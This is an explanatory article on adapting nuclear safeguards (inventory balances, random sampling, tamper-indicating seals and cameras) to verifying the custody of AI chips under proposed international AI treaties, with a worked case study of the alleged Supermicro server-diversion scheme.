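# Nuclear safeguards seals, cameras and item counting applied to the custody of AI chips

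## What are containment and surveillance, and why propose them for AI chips?

International inspectors use containment and surveillance to keep track of nuclear material between visits. Containment is the physical barrier around the material, such as a wall, a cask or a bolted lid, usually with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Surveillance is observation, now mostly by camera. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites since 1962, relies on both to check that states use their uranium and plutonium as declared. More recently, researchers working on international limits for AI have proposed treating AI chips in much the same way. The chips would sit in declared buildings, where inspectors would count them and use seals and cameras to monitor them between counts.

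Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material they use for peaceful purposes. Safeguards are the measures the agency uses to verify that this material, and the plants that handle it, are used as declared. Inspectors mainly look for diversion, the undeclared removal of material, including when someone leaves a fake in its place.

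The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the facility, keeps an inventory, the state reports it to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the report with what they find at the facility. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), they count items such as fuel assemblies or containers of powder to see whether any are missing. They also measure items with radiation detectors, accurate to a few per cent, to see whether part of the contents is missing. To detect an operator removing tiny amounts over a long time, they send samples to a laboratory, where the error is typically under 1 per cent. Item counting matters most for AI chips, because an operator can't remove a small fraction of a processor as it could with powder.

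All this establishes what was there on the day of the visit. Containment and surveillance preserve that result until the next visit. This costs less, and annoys the operator less, than sending inspectors back every few weeks to measure everything again. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) still describes the accounting of material as fundamental, with containment and surveillance as a complement to it. Containment and surveillance are meant to maintain continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken, trustworthy record that an item is still the one the inspectors verified and that nobody has altered it.

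### A spent-fuel pond and a cask

Spent fuel is a good example because it comes in separate, countable objects. A reactor burns its fuel in assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods. When the fuel is used up, the assemblies contain plutonium, and the operator moves them to a deep pool of water to cool. An inspector counts them from above and uses a viewing device to look for the faint blue glow that irradiated fuel produces in water, which a dummy would lack.

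Surveillance covers the time between inspections, typically with two or more cameras that view the whole spent fuel pond. The IAEA sets the interval between pictures well below the shortest time needed to remove a fuel assembly, so that at least two images capture the move and show its direction. The method works best in storage areas with little activity that could be mistaken for a removal.

Later the operator may load some of the assemblies into a cask, a thick-walled container for dry storage. Operators will keep these casks for a long time and don't intend to open them for periodic stocktaking, as Richter points out in *Containment and Surveillance*. Inspectors therefore have one good chance to verify what goes in. After that the cask is the containment, and a seal joins the lid to the body. The seal has to be unique and show whether anyone has opened it, but it doesn't have to be strong.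 The IAEA defines the seal as only one part of a sealing system, and inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached to it, because an intact seal is useless if the cask has a hole in the bottom. The agency can also seal a cask to an immovable object so that nobody has to lift it to check the underside.

Richter describes containment and surveillance as a way of registering anomalies. They do not detect diversion directly, and many anomalies have innocent causes, such as a camera losing power or a worker cutting a seal by mistake. After an anomaly, inspectors have to go back and verify the material itself, which is hard when it is in a closed cask. The IAEA therefore often uses two independent devices for hard-to-reach material, so that no single fault or trick would defeat both. Richter adds that without quantitative measurements, inspectors cannot calculate a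 detection probability, which is the chance that their plan would reveal a diversion of a given size.

### From fuel assemblies to accelerators

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for AI work, such as a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or a TPU from Google. Computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and draws 700 watts. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever type of chip provides it.

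Manufacturers mount a few accelerators in a tray, a flat server unit that slides into a rack. The rack is a tall cabinet that also holds power supplies, network switches and cooling connections, and rows of racks fill a data hall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for instance, is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 accelerators in 18 trays of four, and each accelerator is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. Accelerators, trays and racks are individually identifiable items that an inspector can count, like the fuel assemblies in the pond. Unlike the assemblies, they run day and night, and technicians replace them when they break.

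### The proposals that need custody

Two documents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, set out what custody of AI chips would involve. In the earlier one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a low-technology route that they consider technically feasible today. States declare the data centres that house AI chips, count the chips, and keep an up-to-date registry of them. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If inspectors visit too rarely to notice that chips have been moved and used elsewhere, the inspectorate (the body that verifies) adds cameras and perimeter controls. The reasoning is almost the same as for spent-fuel ponds. Scher and Thiergart also include tamper-evident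 seals among their building blocks, but warn that seals help to detect violators and do not by themselves prevent tampering.

For now, custody depends on people, cameras and seals because the high-technology alternative, a chip that reports its own location, is not yet secure. Such a chip could establish its location by timing its replies to servers around the world, for example, which would remove the need for foreign inspectors. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. A year later, in the institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) knew of no significant progress and allowed another two to five years.

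One reason to track the chips and not just the buildings is that the most advanced chips come from few places. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to house AI chips. Another reason is that a lost accelerator is hard to find again. Plutonium emits radiation, but an accelerator has no notable physical signature and from any distance looks like other computer equipment. Inspectors who lost track of chips would have fewer ways to find them, so they would depend more on never losing track.

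The draft treaty would make this binding on a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body as the inspectorate. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would have to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips on its territory, bring it into a declared facility, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, network connections and, where they exist, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of these chips, even within the country, would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer and demand chain-of-custody records. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and give notice as soon as practicable.

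Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip would count as a working one until the inspectorate had certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory and continue until they are installed in a declared cluster. Owners would keep their chips and could go on using them for permitted work. Most sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are once the inspectorate had fitted them out, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities. International inspectors would accompany the major transfers.

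The treaty's timetable is not quite consistent. The treaty text gives states 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters, while the implementation appendix starts with the biggest sites on day 1, reaches clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, and then allows two years for the smallest. The appendix's schedule seems more believable. Much of the technical detail would go into annexes that negotiators have yet to write, and the authors concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

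### Why 16 H100-equivalents

The draft treaty counts a cluster as "sizeable", and therefore covers it, if it exceeds either 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), and if its chips share a location, have fast connections to one another, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed this threshold by accident. A data centre would exceed it with two trays from an NVL72 rack.

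The 16-chip limit follows from the treaty's limits on training, the process that produces an AI model. States would have to report training runs above 10²² operations and get approval for them, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. At 8-bit precision, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of that, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster just below the limit could therefore do small runs freely, but a forbidden run would take more than two years.

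The same arithmetic shows how quickly a custody system must detect a loss. A hundred diverted H100s would reach the forbidden level in 117 days, a thousand in 12 days, and ten thousand in just over one day. For comparison, the IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components, and it uses such estimates to decide how soon it has to detect a diversion. A register submitted every 90 days could arrive long after a thousand diverted chips had reached the forbidden level. Detecting the loss in time would require monitoring between registers, which cameras and seals could provide. These figures assume that whoever took the chips has a site ready with adequate power and networking.

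The paper proposing this threshold calls it a best guess. It describes finding clusters near the limit as challenging and suggests the limit could be lowered to 8. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, any fixed limit would become obsolete fairly soon unless research into better algorithms also stopped. The draft treaty would restrict that research too.

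### What custody has to reveal

The most obvious event to watch for is removal. A technician could wheel out a tray in a crate marked for repair and never bring it back. A count at the next visit would expose this, so a careful operator would leave a replacement, either a tray with the right label and dead boards inside or a genuine tray with its accelerators removed. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes using dummy fuel assemblies for the same purpose. It also includes borrowing, where the operator brings in real material from another site during the inspection. The agency can respond by inspecting several sites at once. Borrowing accelerators would be physically much easier than borrowing nuclear material, because a tray needs no radiation shielding and fits into an ordinary van.

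An operator with smuggled accelerators could hide them in empty slots among the declared ones in a monitored hall, which already has the power, cooling and networking that a secret cluster needs. A count that only confirms that the listed chips are present would miss these undeclared additions. Nuclear seals show whether anyone has put something into a container, as well as whether anyone has taken something out.

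Someone could also alter the system without moving any chips, by changing the firmware, bypassing a monitoring device, or running faster cables between racks so that chips meant only for serving users can train a model together. The draft treaty's register lists network connections, so new cables would at least make the declaration false, but an inspector who only reads serial numbers would not notice such changes.

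These four events all concern declared facilities. Seals and cameras there cannot find chips that never entered the register. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. To find such chips, the draft relies on sales records, intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

### Where the chips are and what they compute

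Both documents treat tracking where chips are as separate from checking what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart make these two separate policy goals and argue that governments can rule out covert, dangerous AI development only if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something else. The draft treaty covers location and use in separate articles. Its tools for checking use include power and network measurements, rerunning declared computing jobs, cameras and resident inspectors.

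Inspectors can learn more from custody checks on spent nuclear fuel than on AI chips. Once they know that a cask of spent fuel is closed and in its place, they know most of what they need. A rack of AI chips with every serial number in order may be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, and inspectors cannot tell which by looking at it. When the inspectorate cannot determine how the chips are being used, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch them off, which makes them more like a cask in storage. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that they stay off.

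## How many chips must inspectors check, and how can they tell a real one?

An inspector who visits a large data centre may carry a register of 100,000 serial numbers. Examining every chip would mean opening every tray, so inspectors would take a random sample, as they do with nuclear material. The sample size depends on how small a loss they want to detect and how sure they want to be of detecting it. Each check must also be able to expose a fake, or a larger sample won't help.

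### Three numbers behind an inspection plan

The IAEA plans its inspections around a significant quantity, a timeliness goal and a detection probability. The significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal is the deadline for detecting a diversion: one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment. The detection probability is the chance that inspectors would detect the diversion of one significant quantity, so at 90 per cent they would miss one such diversion in ten.

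Nobody has agreed on these numbers for AI chips. An obvious candidate for the significant quantity is the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. Ten thousand H100s working at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, some 300 times the draft treaty's limit on training runs. Baker had rules on very large training runs in mind, while the draft treaty would ban much smaller ones. The two proposals therefore differ by a factor of at least 600 in the number that most affects the cost of inspection.

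The timeliness goal is harder to define for chips than for plutonium, because a hidden cluster gets closer to the forbidden level every day it runs, while eight kilograms of plutonium in a hidden store remain eight kilograms. The forbidden level for H100s is about 11,600 chip-days, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the number of days they run. Inspectors who need 90 days to detect a loss would therefore have to catch any loss above about 130 H100s. If they could detect losses within a week, the significant quantity could rise to about 1,650.

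The numbers would also go out of date if the cluster size that needs monitoring shrinks about threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a significant quantity of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, whereas the figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium has stood for decades.

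Scher and Thiergart warn that the decline could speed up if AI systems take over AI research. But they also argue that whoever has the most computing power benefits from better algorithms too, so inspectors concerned only with the world's most capable systems could concentrate on the largest clusters. That argument doesn't help the draft treaty much, which is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

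Baker used a detection probability of 90 per cent. The right value depends partly on what a cheating state stands to gain and lose. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret AI project might accept a much higher risk of discovery than a company hoping for extra profit.

### The inventory balance

Inspectors need a list they can trust before they sample from it. The basic check on the list is a balance:

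opening stock + receipts − shipments = closing stock

Suppose a data centre starts the quarter with 100,800 accelerators, receives 1,200 replacements and ships out 1,150 broken ones. It should finish with 100,850. If a full count finds 100,834, 16 are missing.

With powders and liquids, the balance almost never comes out exactly because every measurement has an error. Nuclear inspectors have to decide whether measurement error can explain the difference. With chips, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. However, a balance of totals would not reveal that someone had swapped one chip for another, so inspectors would also have to balance the serial numbers. Every number on the closing list should appear on the opening list or on a receipt, and every number that has disappeared should match a shipment. That shipment should match a receipt at another site or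 a certificate of destruction.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. One is the Physical Inventory Listing, in which a nuclear facility itemises its material by type, quantity, location and form, and notes any changes since the last report. Krawec's equivalent is a Hardware Inventory Report covering all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, host processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Developers or data-centre operators would submit it in confidence, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA.

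The longer list could help inspectors more than a list of chips alone. If a hall has far more cooling or networking equipment than its declared chips need, inspectors would want to know why. Krawec considers the inventory report a sound idea but rates its feasibility as low at present, because no international body has the power to demand it. By contrast, Krawec rates a shared database of public information about AI development as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. If states ever created the draft treaty's inspectorate, it would have the power to demand the inventory report.

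Even with an accurate-looking list, an operator could avoid showing inspectors a particular chip by claiming that it left the building the day before. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period between receiving and shipping it, so that this excuse isn't always available. Inspectors would name a random set of identifiers from the register, and the operator would have to show them those chips.

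This procedure finds missing chips but not extra ones. To find extra chips, Baker proposes that inspectors start in the server room instead, count the chips there, and check whether the identifiers of a random sample are in the register. They would watch the exits at the same time, because the operator could otherwise move undeclared chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it. Baker also recommends that inspections happen at random times and on short notice.

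### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a site holds *N* items, of which *D* are missing or fake, and inspectors examine *n* items at random. The chance that any particular missing item falls outside the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*. The inspectors find nothing only if all *D* fall outside it, and the probability of that is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. They set this equal to β, the risk of missing the diversion that they are willing to accept, and solve for *n*:

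*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

The detection probability is 1 − β, so for 95 per cent detection β is 0.05. The formula is approximate because it treats the *D* missing items as independent of one another. It gives a sample slightly larger than necessary, which is safer than one that is too small.

For example, a data centre with 1,400 racks, each holding 18 trays of four accelerators, has 25,200 trays and 100,800 accelerators. If 16 accelerators are missing, β^(1/*D*) is 0.05^(1/16), or 0.829, and the sample is 100,800 × 0.171, or about 17,200 accelerators. The table gives the results for this and three other diversions, all at a 95 per cent chance of detection. Checking a tray or rack means examining every accelerator in it.

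| Diversion | Items to sample from (*N*) | Missing or incomplete items (*D*) | Checks needed (*n*) | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 scattered accelerators | 100,800 accelerators | 16 | about 17,200 | 17% |
| 4 whole trays | 25,200 trays | 4 | about 13,300 | 53% |
| 16 accelerators from one rack | 1,400 racks | 1 | 1,330 | 95% |
| 14 whole racks | 1,400 racks | 14 | about 270 | 19% |

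The 17,200 single-chip checks would work wherever the 16 missing accelerators had been taken from, because every accelerator is equally likely to be selected. But the checks would be spread over about 13,300 trays and practically every rack. If inspectors instead examined all four accelerators in each tray they opened, they could check 17,200 accelerators by opening only 4,300 trays. This would give them a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who had taken 16 accelerators from 16 different trays. An operator who knew the plan would take four whole trays instead, and would escape detection almost half of the time. To restore 95 per cent detection, the inspectors would have to open 13,300 trays, more than half of the total.

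Checking whole racks has the same weakness. If all 16 missing accelerators come from one rack, inspectors must examine 95 per cent of the racks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If 14 racks are missing, 270 rack checks give the same chance, but those racks hold 1,008 accelerators, a far larger loss.

These figures count one accelerator as one H100-equivalent. Seven of the faster accelerators in an NVL72 rack would exceed the draft treaty's limit, which would raise the number of single-chip checks to about 35,100. Cutting the significant quantity from 16 accelerators to five would raise the number to about 45,400. Changing the detection probability makes less difference. For 16 scattered accelerators, inspectors need about 13,500 checks at 90 per cent and about 25,200 at 99 per cent.

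A state could also spread the diversion over several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to train one model across many data centres at an acceptable cost, so the diverted chips wouldn't have to end up in the same place. If a state took one accelerator from each of 16 data centres like the one above, 17,200 checks at a single site would give inspectors only a 17 per cent chance of finding the loss there. They would have to make that many checks at all 16 sites, about 275,000 in total, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one loss.

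Baker's estimate for the whole world looks much more manageable, at 58,000 to 580,000 chip examinations a year for 90 per cent detection. The formula above reproduces both figures. Baker assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion chips, far above production at the time, but also assumed that a violation would take at least 10,000 of them. If a violation took only 16 chips, inspectors would need to make 335 million examinations a year. For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and check 25,000 seals a year. The argument that chip inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones therefore depends on allowing fairly large losses of chips.

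### Why earlier checks are worth preserving

Without seals or cameras, the operator could remove a chip as soon as the inspectors left. A thousand diverted H100s can reach the forbidden level in 12 days, so inspectors who relied on sampling alone would have to repeat the 270 rack checks at least every 12 days.

Inspectors need to examine each accelerator thoroughly only once, for example when the operator installs the rack, if seals and cameras preserve the result. After that they mainly look for signs of tampering. If the seal or camera record fails for one row of 20 racks, they have to re-verify only the 1,440 accelerators in that row. Seals and cameras save the most work when inspectors care about small diversions, because finding a small loss by sampling can mean checking almost the whole inventory.

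Inspectors could make fewer checks if they only needed to catch a forbidden training run before it finished. They could stay on site and examine a new random sample of about 26 accelerators each day, which is roughly 9,500 checks a year in a hall of 100,800. If 16 H100s were missing, a day's checks would usually not reveal it, but those chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand missing H100s would need only 12 days, but each day's checks would be much more likely to reveal that some were gone. In both cases, inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the loss before the run was complete.

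Under this plan, inspectors might not discover the diversion until the last day of the run, too late for anyone to act. After two years of threefold improvement in algorithms, they would need about 235 checks a day to do equally well. The calculation also assumes that the diverted chips work alone, but a state might add them to a cluster of smuggled chips and finish sooner. Daily spot checks therefore seem useful alongside seals and cameras, but not good enough to replace them.

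### Telling a real chip from a fake

All these sample sizes assume that a check never mistakes a fake for a real chip. If a check exposes a fake half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks, 34,400 instead of 17,200 for the scattered accelerators. If it exposes fewer than about 17 per cent of fakes, even checking all 100,800 accelerators would not give a 95 per cent chance of detection.

Reading the printed serial number is the easiest check, and inspectors could do it for every tray without switching anything off. It confirms only that a label with the right number is there. Anyone can copy a label or move it to another tray, and a label on the outside doesn't show what is inside.

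Inspectors can learn more by opening the tray and comparing the boards with reference photographs, or by weighing or X-raying it. These checks would expose an empty case, or a genuine tray with one accelerator removed (the equivalent of what the IAEA calls a partial defect). The operator would have to take the tray out of service first and, in a liquid-cooled rack, disconnect the coolant. The hardest fake to detect this way would be a real accelerator that no longer works, because it looks the same as a working one. A large data centre produces a steady supply of failed accelerators, which is a good reason for the draft treaty's strict rule on broken chips.

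A chip can also identify itself cryptographically. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and gives the inspectorate a matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A copied label cannot pass this test, and the chip can stay in its rack. As with chips that report their own location, someone could extract the key. A cheat could also leave the key in place and use a fake tray to forward the random number over a hidden connection to the genuine chip in another building and return its answer. Timing the answer can rule out a chip on another continent, but a kilometre of optical fibre adds only about ten millionths of a second to the round trip.

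Inspectors can also test a tray under load. They give it a computing job with inputs they have just chosen, so that nobody can prepare the answer, and time the result. A dead board fails immediately. If the job takes four accelerators 60 seconds and divides evenly between them, three accelerators would need 80 seconds. The test can't distinguish one H100 from another, so accelerators borrowed from another site for the day would pass. The operator could also send the job to other machines unless the inspectors first disconnected the tray from the network. The tray can't do its normal work during the test.

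With power accounting, inspectors would compare the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need, without interrupting the site's operations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including the other equipment. At that rate, 100,800 H100s would need about 121 megawatts, and removing 16 would reduce this by 19 kilowatts, or less than 0.02 per cent. Ordinary changes in workload would hide a difference that small. A meter on each rack would make the loss easier to detect, because 16 accelerators are 22 per cent of a rack of 72. Even then, an operator could install an electric heater to draw the missing power.

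Some of these methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Inspectors could disconnect a tray from outside networks, check the keys of its four accelerators, and then run the test job on all four at once. A substitute that passed would need about as much computing power as the original, so the operator would gain little from the swap. Inspectors would still have to test several sites on the same day to rule out borrowed accelerators. Since such a test takes much longer than reading a label, they would probably read all the labels and test a random sample of the trays.

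### The Supermicro case

A recent criminal case shows what can happen when auditors rely on labels. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

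Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At 2025 prices, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit.

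According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers in a Southeast Asian company's warehouses, in place of the real ones that Supermicro's compliance team wanted to see. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) gives more detail from the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff to conduct an audit in late 2024. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people to set up the replicas. During that audit, the compliance employee was off site, being entertained at the customer's expense. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses, and Liaw placed new orders within days.

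The US Department of Commerce sent its own inspector in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by unpacking some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes, and repacking everything in Supermicro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, another summary of the indictment, adds that Chang helped produce false leases that made it look as if the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

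Much of this remains unproven. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, but Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. On 8 December 2026, with Liaw still awaiting trial, prosecutors announced charges against another alleged conspirator, Shuwei "Sam" Shao (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were really for (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

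If the allegations are true, a larger sample would not have helped the auditors in August 2025. They could have read all 2,107 labels, or collected photographs of them, and still found nothing wrong. The inventory could also have balanced, because the customer had bought the servers and had units in its warehouses to count. A few technical tests would have been enough. Even if only half of the units were replicas, switching on five at random would have had a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

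An international inspectorate would have some advantages over Supermicro's auditors, because it would choose its own inspectors and have no sales to lose by finding a problem. But a state could afford better replicas than a group of smugglers could, and it could remove stickers just as easily. The replicas in this case were also in boxes in a warehouse, where nobody expects a server to be running. To test chips in storage, inspectors would have to pick the boxes themselves, unpack the servers and connect them to power, and also to cooling if they are liquid-cooled.

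## What does an intact seal prove?

A seal can preserve the result of testing a tray only if an intact seal means that nobody has touched the tray since the test. Nuclear inspectors depend on this reasoning. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2026 that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, wanted inspectors to return to Iran, first to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing.

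### A seal is not a lock

A seal only shows that someone has been in, whereas a lock keeps people out or at least slows them down. Anyone can tear the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, for example, but it is hard to put back. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that spent years trying to defeat seals. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005), he calls "tamper-resistant" misleading because resisting is what locks do, and "tamper-proof" worse because nobody could ever prove it. The accurate term is "tamper-indicating". Some commercial products combine a lock and a seal, but Johnston thinks they do neither job as well as separate devices would.

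An AI inspectorate mainly needs evidence of access. Locks would not help it much, because the operator owns the building, employs the guards and has the tools to cut through them. A flimsy seal even has an advantage in a data centre, because if a cooling pipe leaks, a technician can break the seal within seconds and explain it afterwards.

### From an intact seal to an untouched rack

Suppose an inspector tests all 72 accelerators in a rack, then shuts and seals the doors, and assume for now that the rack's cooling and cabling allow this. Three months later the seal is intact. To conclude that the same 72 accelerators are still inside, the inspector has to be confident of four things.

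The seal has to be the original, and a printed number can't prove that a seal or a tray is the original. The IAEA requires each seal to have a feature that inspectors can measure but nobody can reproduce (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024, *Puck Passive Loop Seal*). Johnston warns that barcodes and radio tags, though useful for keeping an inventory, rarely help much in detecting tampering.

An intact seal is proof only if nobody has opened the original seal and restored it. The seal therefore needs parts that change permanently when someone opens its body or pulls out the wire.

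The inspector must also have applied the seal correctly. The wire has to hold the doors shut, the seal has to be fully closed, and the record has to name the right rack. If the wire ran only through a handle on one door, the seal could stay intact while people used the other door.

Finally, the container must have no other way in. The IAEA checks the whole surface of nuclear containers, including the welds. It can use a laser to map the cracks, pits and dents in a weld, then compare the map with an earlier one to see whether anyone has cut the container open and rewelded it. A rack consists mostly of thin panels and openings for pipes and cables, so this condition would probably be the hardest to meet.

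Even if all four conditions hold, an intact seal only preserves what the inspector established on the first day. If the inspector sealed a rack of replicas, the intact seal would show only that the same replicas are still there.

How much an intact seal proves also depends on how likely an opening is to leave a visible trace. Suppose inspectors initially believe there is a 1 per cent chance that the operator has opened a particular rack. If the seal would reveal an opening 90 per cent of the time, finding it intact lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If the seal would reveal only half of all openings, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. If the operator can reliably restore the seal, the chance stays at 1 per cent.

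A damaged seal does not prove cheating either. If one seal in a hundred breaks by accident, then even with the 90 per cent seal, slightly under half of the damaged seals would be on racks that someone had opened. White and colleagues ran into false alarms at Sandia National Laboratories in the US with an experimental seal they developed, whose contents turn black when air gets in. Of 83 seals they assembled for testing, one changed colour too early when it left the air-free workspace, and four more when the team inserted the wire. Others darkened so much within three or four months that an inspector could have mistaken them for opened ones.

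### How four IAEA seals work

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. According to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, more than 17,000 of these were passive seals, which work without electricity. If each of the data centre's 25,200 trays had its own seal, a single round of inspection would require almost as many checks as the IAEA made in all of 2021. With one seal per rack, it would require 1,400.

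The metal cap seal, in service since the 1960s, is a coin-sized copper and brass capsule with a wire that loops around whatever the inspector wants to keep closed. Before issuing a seal, IAEA staff scratch a random pattern into its inner surfaces by hand and record it. The inspector threads the wire through and snaps the cap onto the base. On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, attaches a new seal, and takes the old one back to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the scratches and solder smears inside with the earlier images. The metal seal is cheap and quick to attach, but comparing the images takes a lot of labour.

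The COBRA seal uses a loop of plastic optical fibre instead of a wire. The fibre has many cores, and closing the seal body around its two ends cuts some of them at random. The inspector then shines a light into the loop and immediately photographs the pattern produced by the remaining cores. On each later visit, inspectors take a new picture and compare it with the previous one, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. A more recent version also has reflective metal particles scattered through its plastic body, which give it a second random pattern.

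The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of laser light through its fibre loop about eight times a second. If someone opens the loop, the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening. Secret keys stored in the seal establish its identity and protect its messages. If anyone opens the housing, the seal erases the keys and becomes unusable. An emergency battery with a life of about ten years ensures that it has enough power to do this. The main batteries last about two years, or the seal can run on external power. Inspectors can read the log on site or remotely. The loop can be more than a kilometre long, and up to 32 seals can share one connection, so 1,400 racks with one seal each would need 44 connections.

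The field verifiable passive seal is the IAEA's replacement for the metal cap seal. It is made from aluminium and polycarbonate, has unique patterns etched into its surfaces, and needs no tools or batteries. After attaching it, the inspector enters its location into a handheld reader and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters. On the next visit, the inspector takes new photographs with the same kind of reader and compares them with the reference photographs on the spot. The reader also automatically records who attached or checked the seal, where, and when. Inspectors previously tracked this information by hand.

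| Seal | What identifies it | Where inspectors check it | When they get the result | Can they use it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Scratches and solder marks inside | Vienna | After the seal has travelled back | No |
| COBRA | Pattern of cut fibres | On site | During the visit | They can recheck it while it stays closed |
| EOSS | Secret keys | On site or remotely | During the visit, or sooner with a remote connection | Yes, after each opening |
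| Field verifiable passive seal | Etched pattern | On site | During the visit | They can recheck it while it stays closed |

The wait for a result would limit which seals are useful for AI chips. Suppose inspectors visit once a month and the laboratory needs two more weeks to examine a metal cap seal. An operator who opened a rack just after a visit would have 44 days before anyone knew. In that time, about 260 diverted H100s could perform the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty forbids. With a seal that inspectors check on site, the operator would have 30 days and need about 390 H100s. With an electronic seal that reports every day, the operator would need about 11,600. These figures ignore the time needed to move and set up the chips, which would make cheating harder in all three cases.

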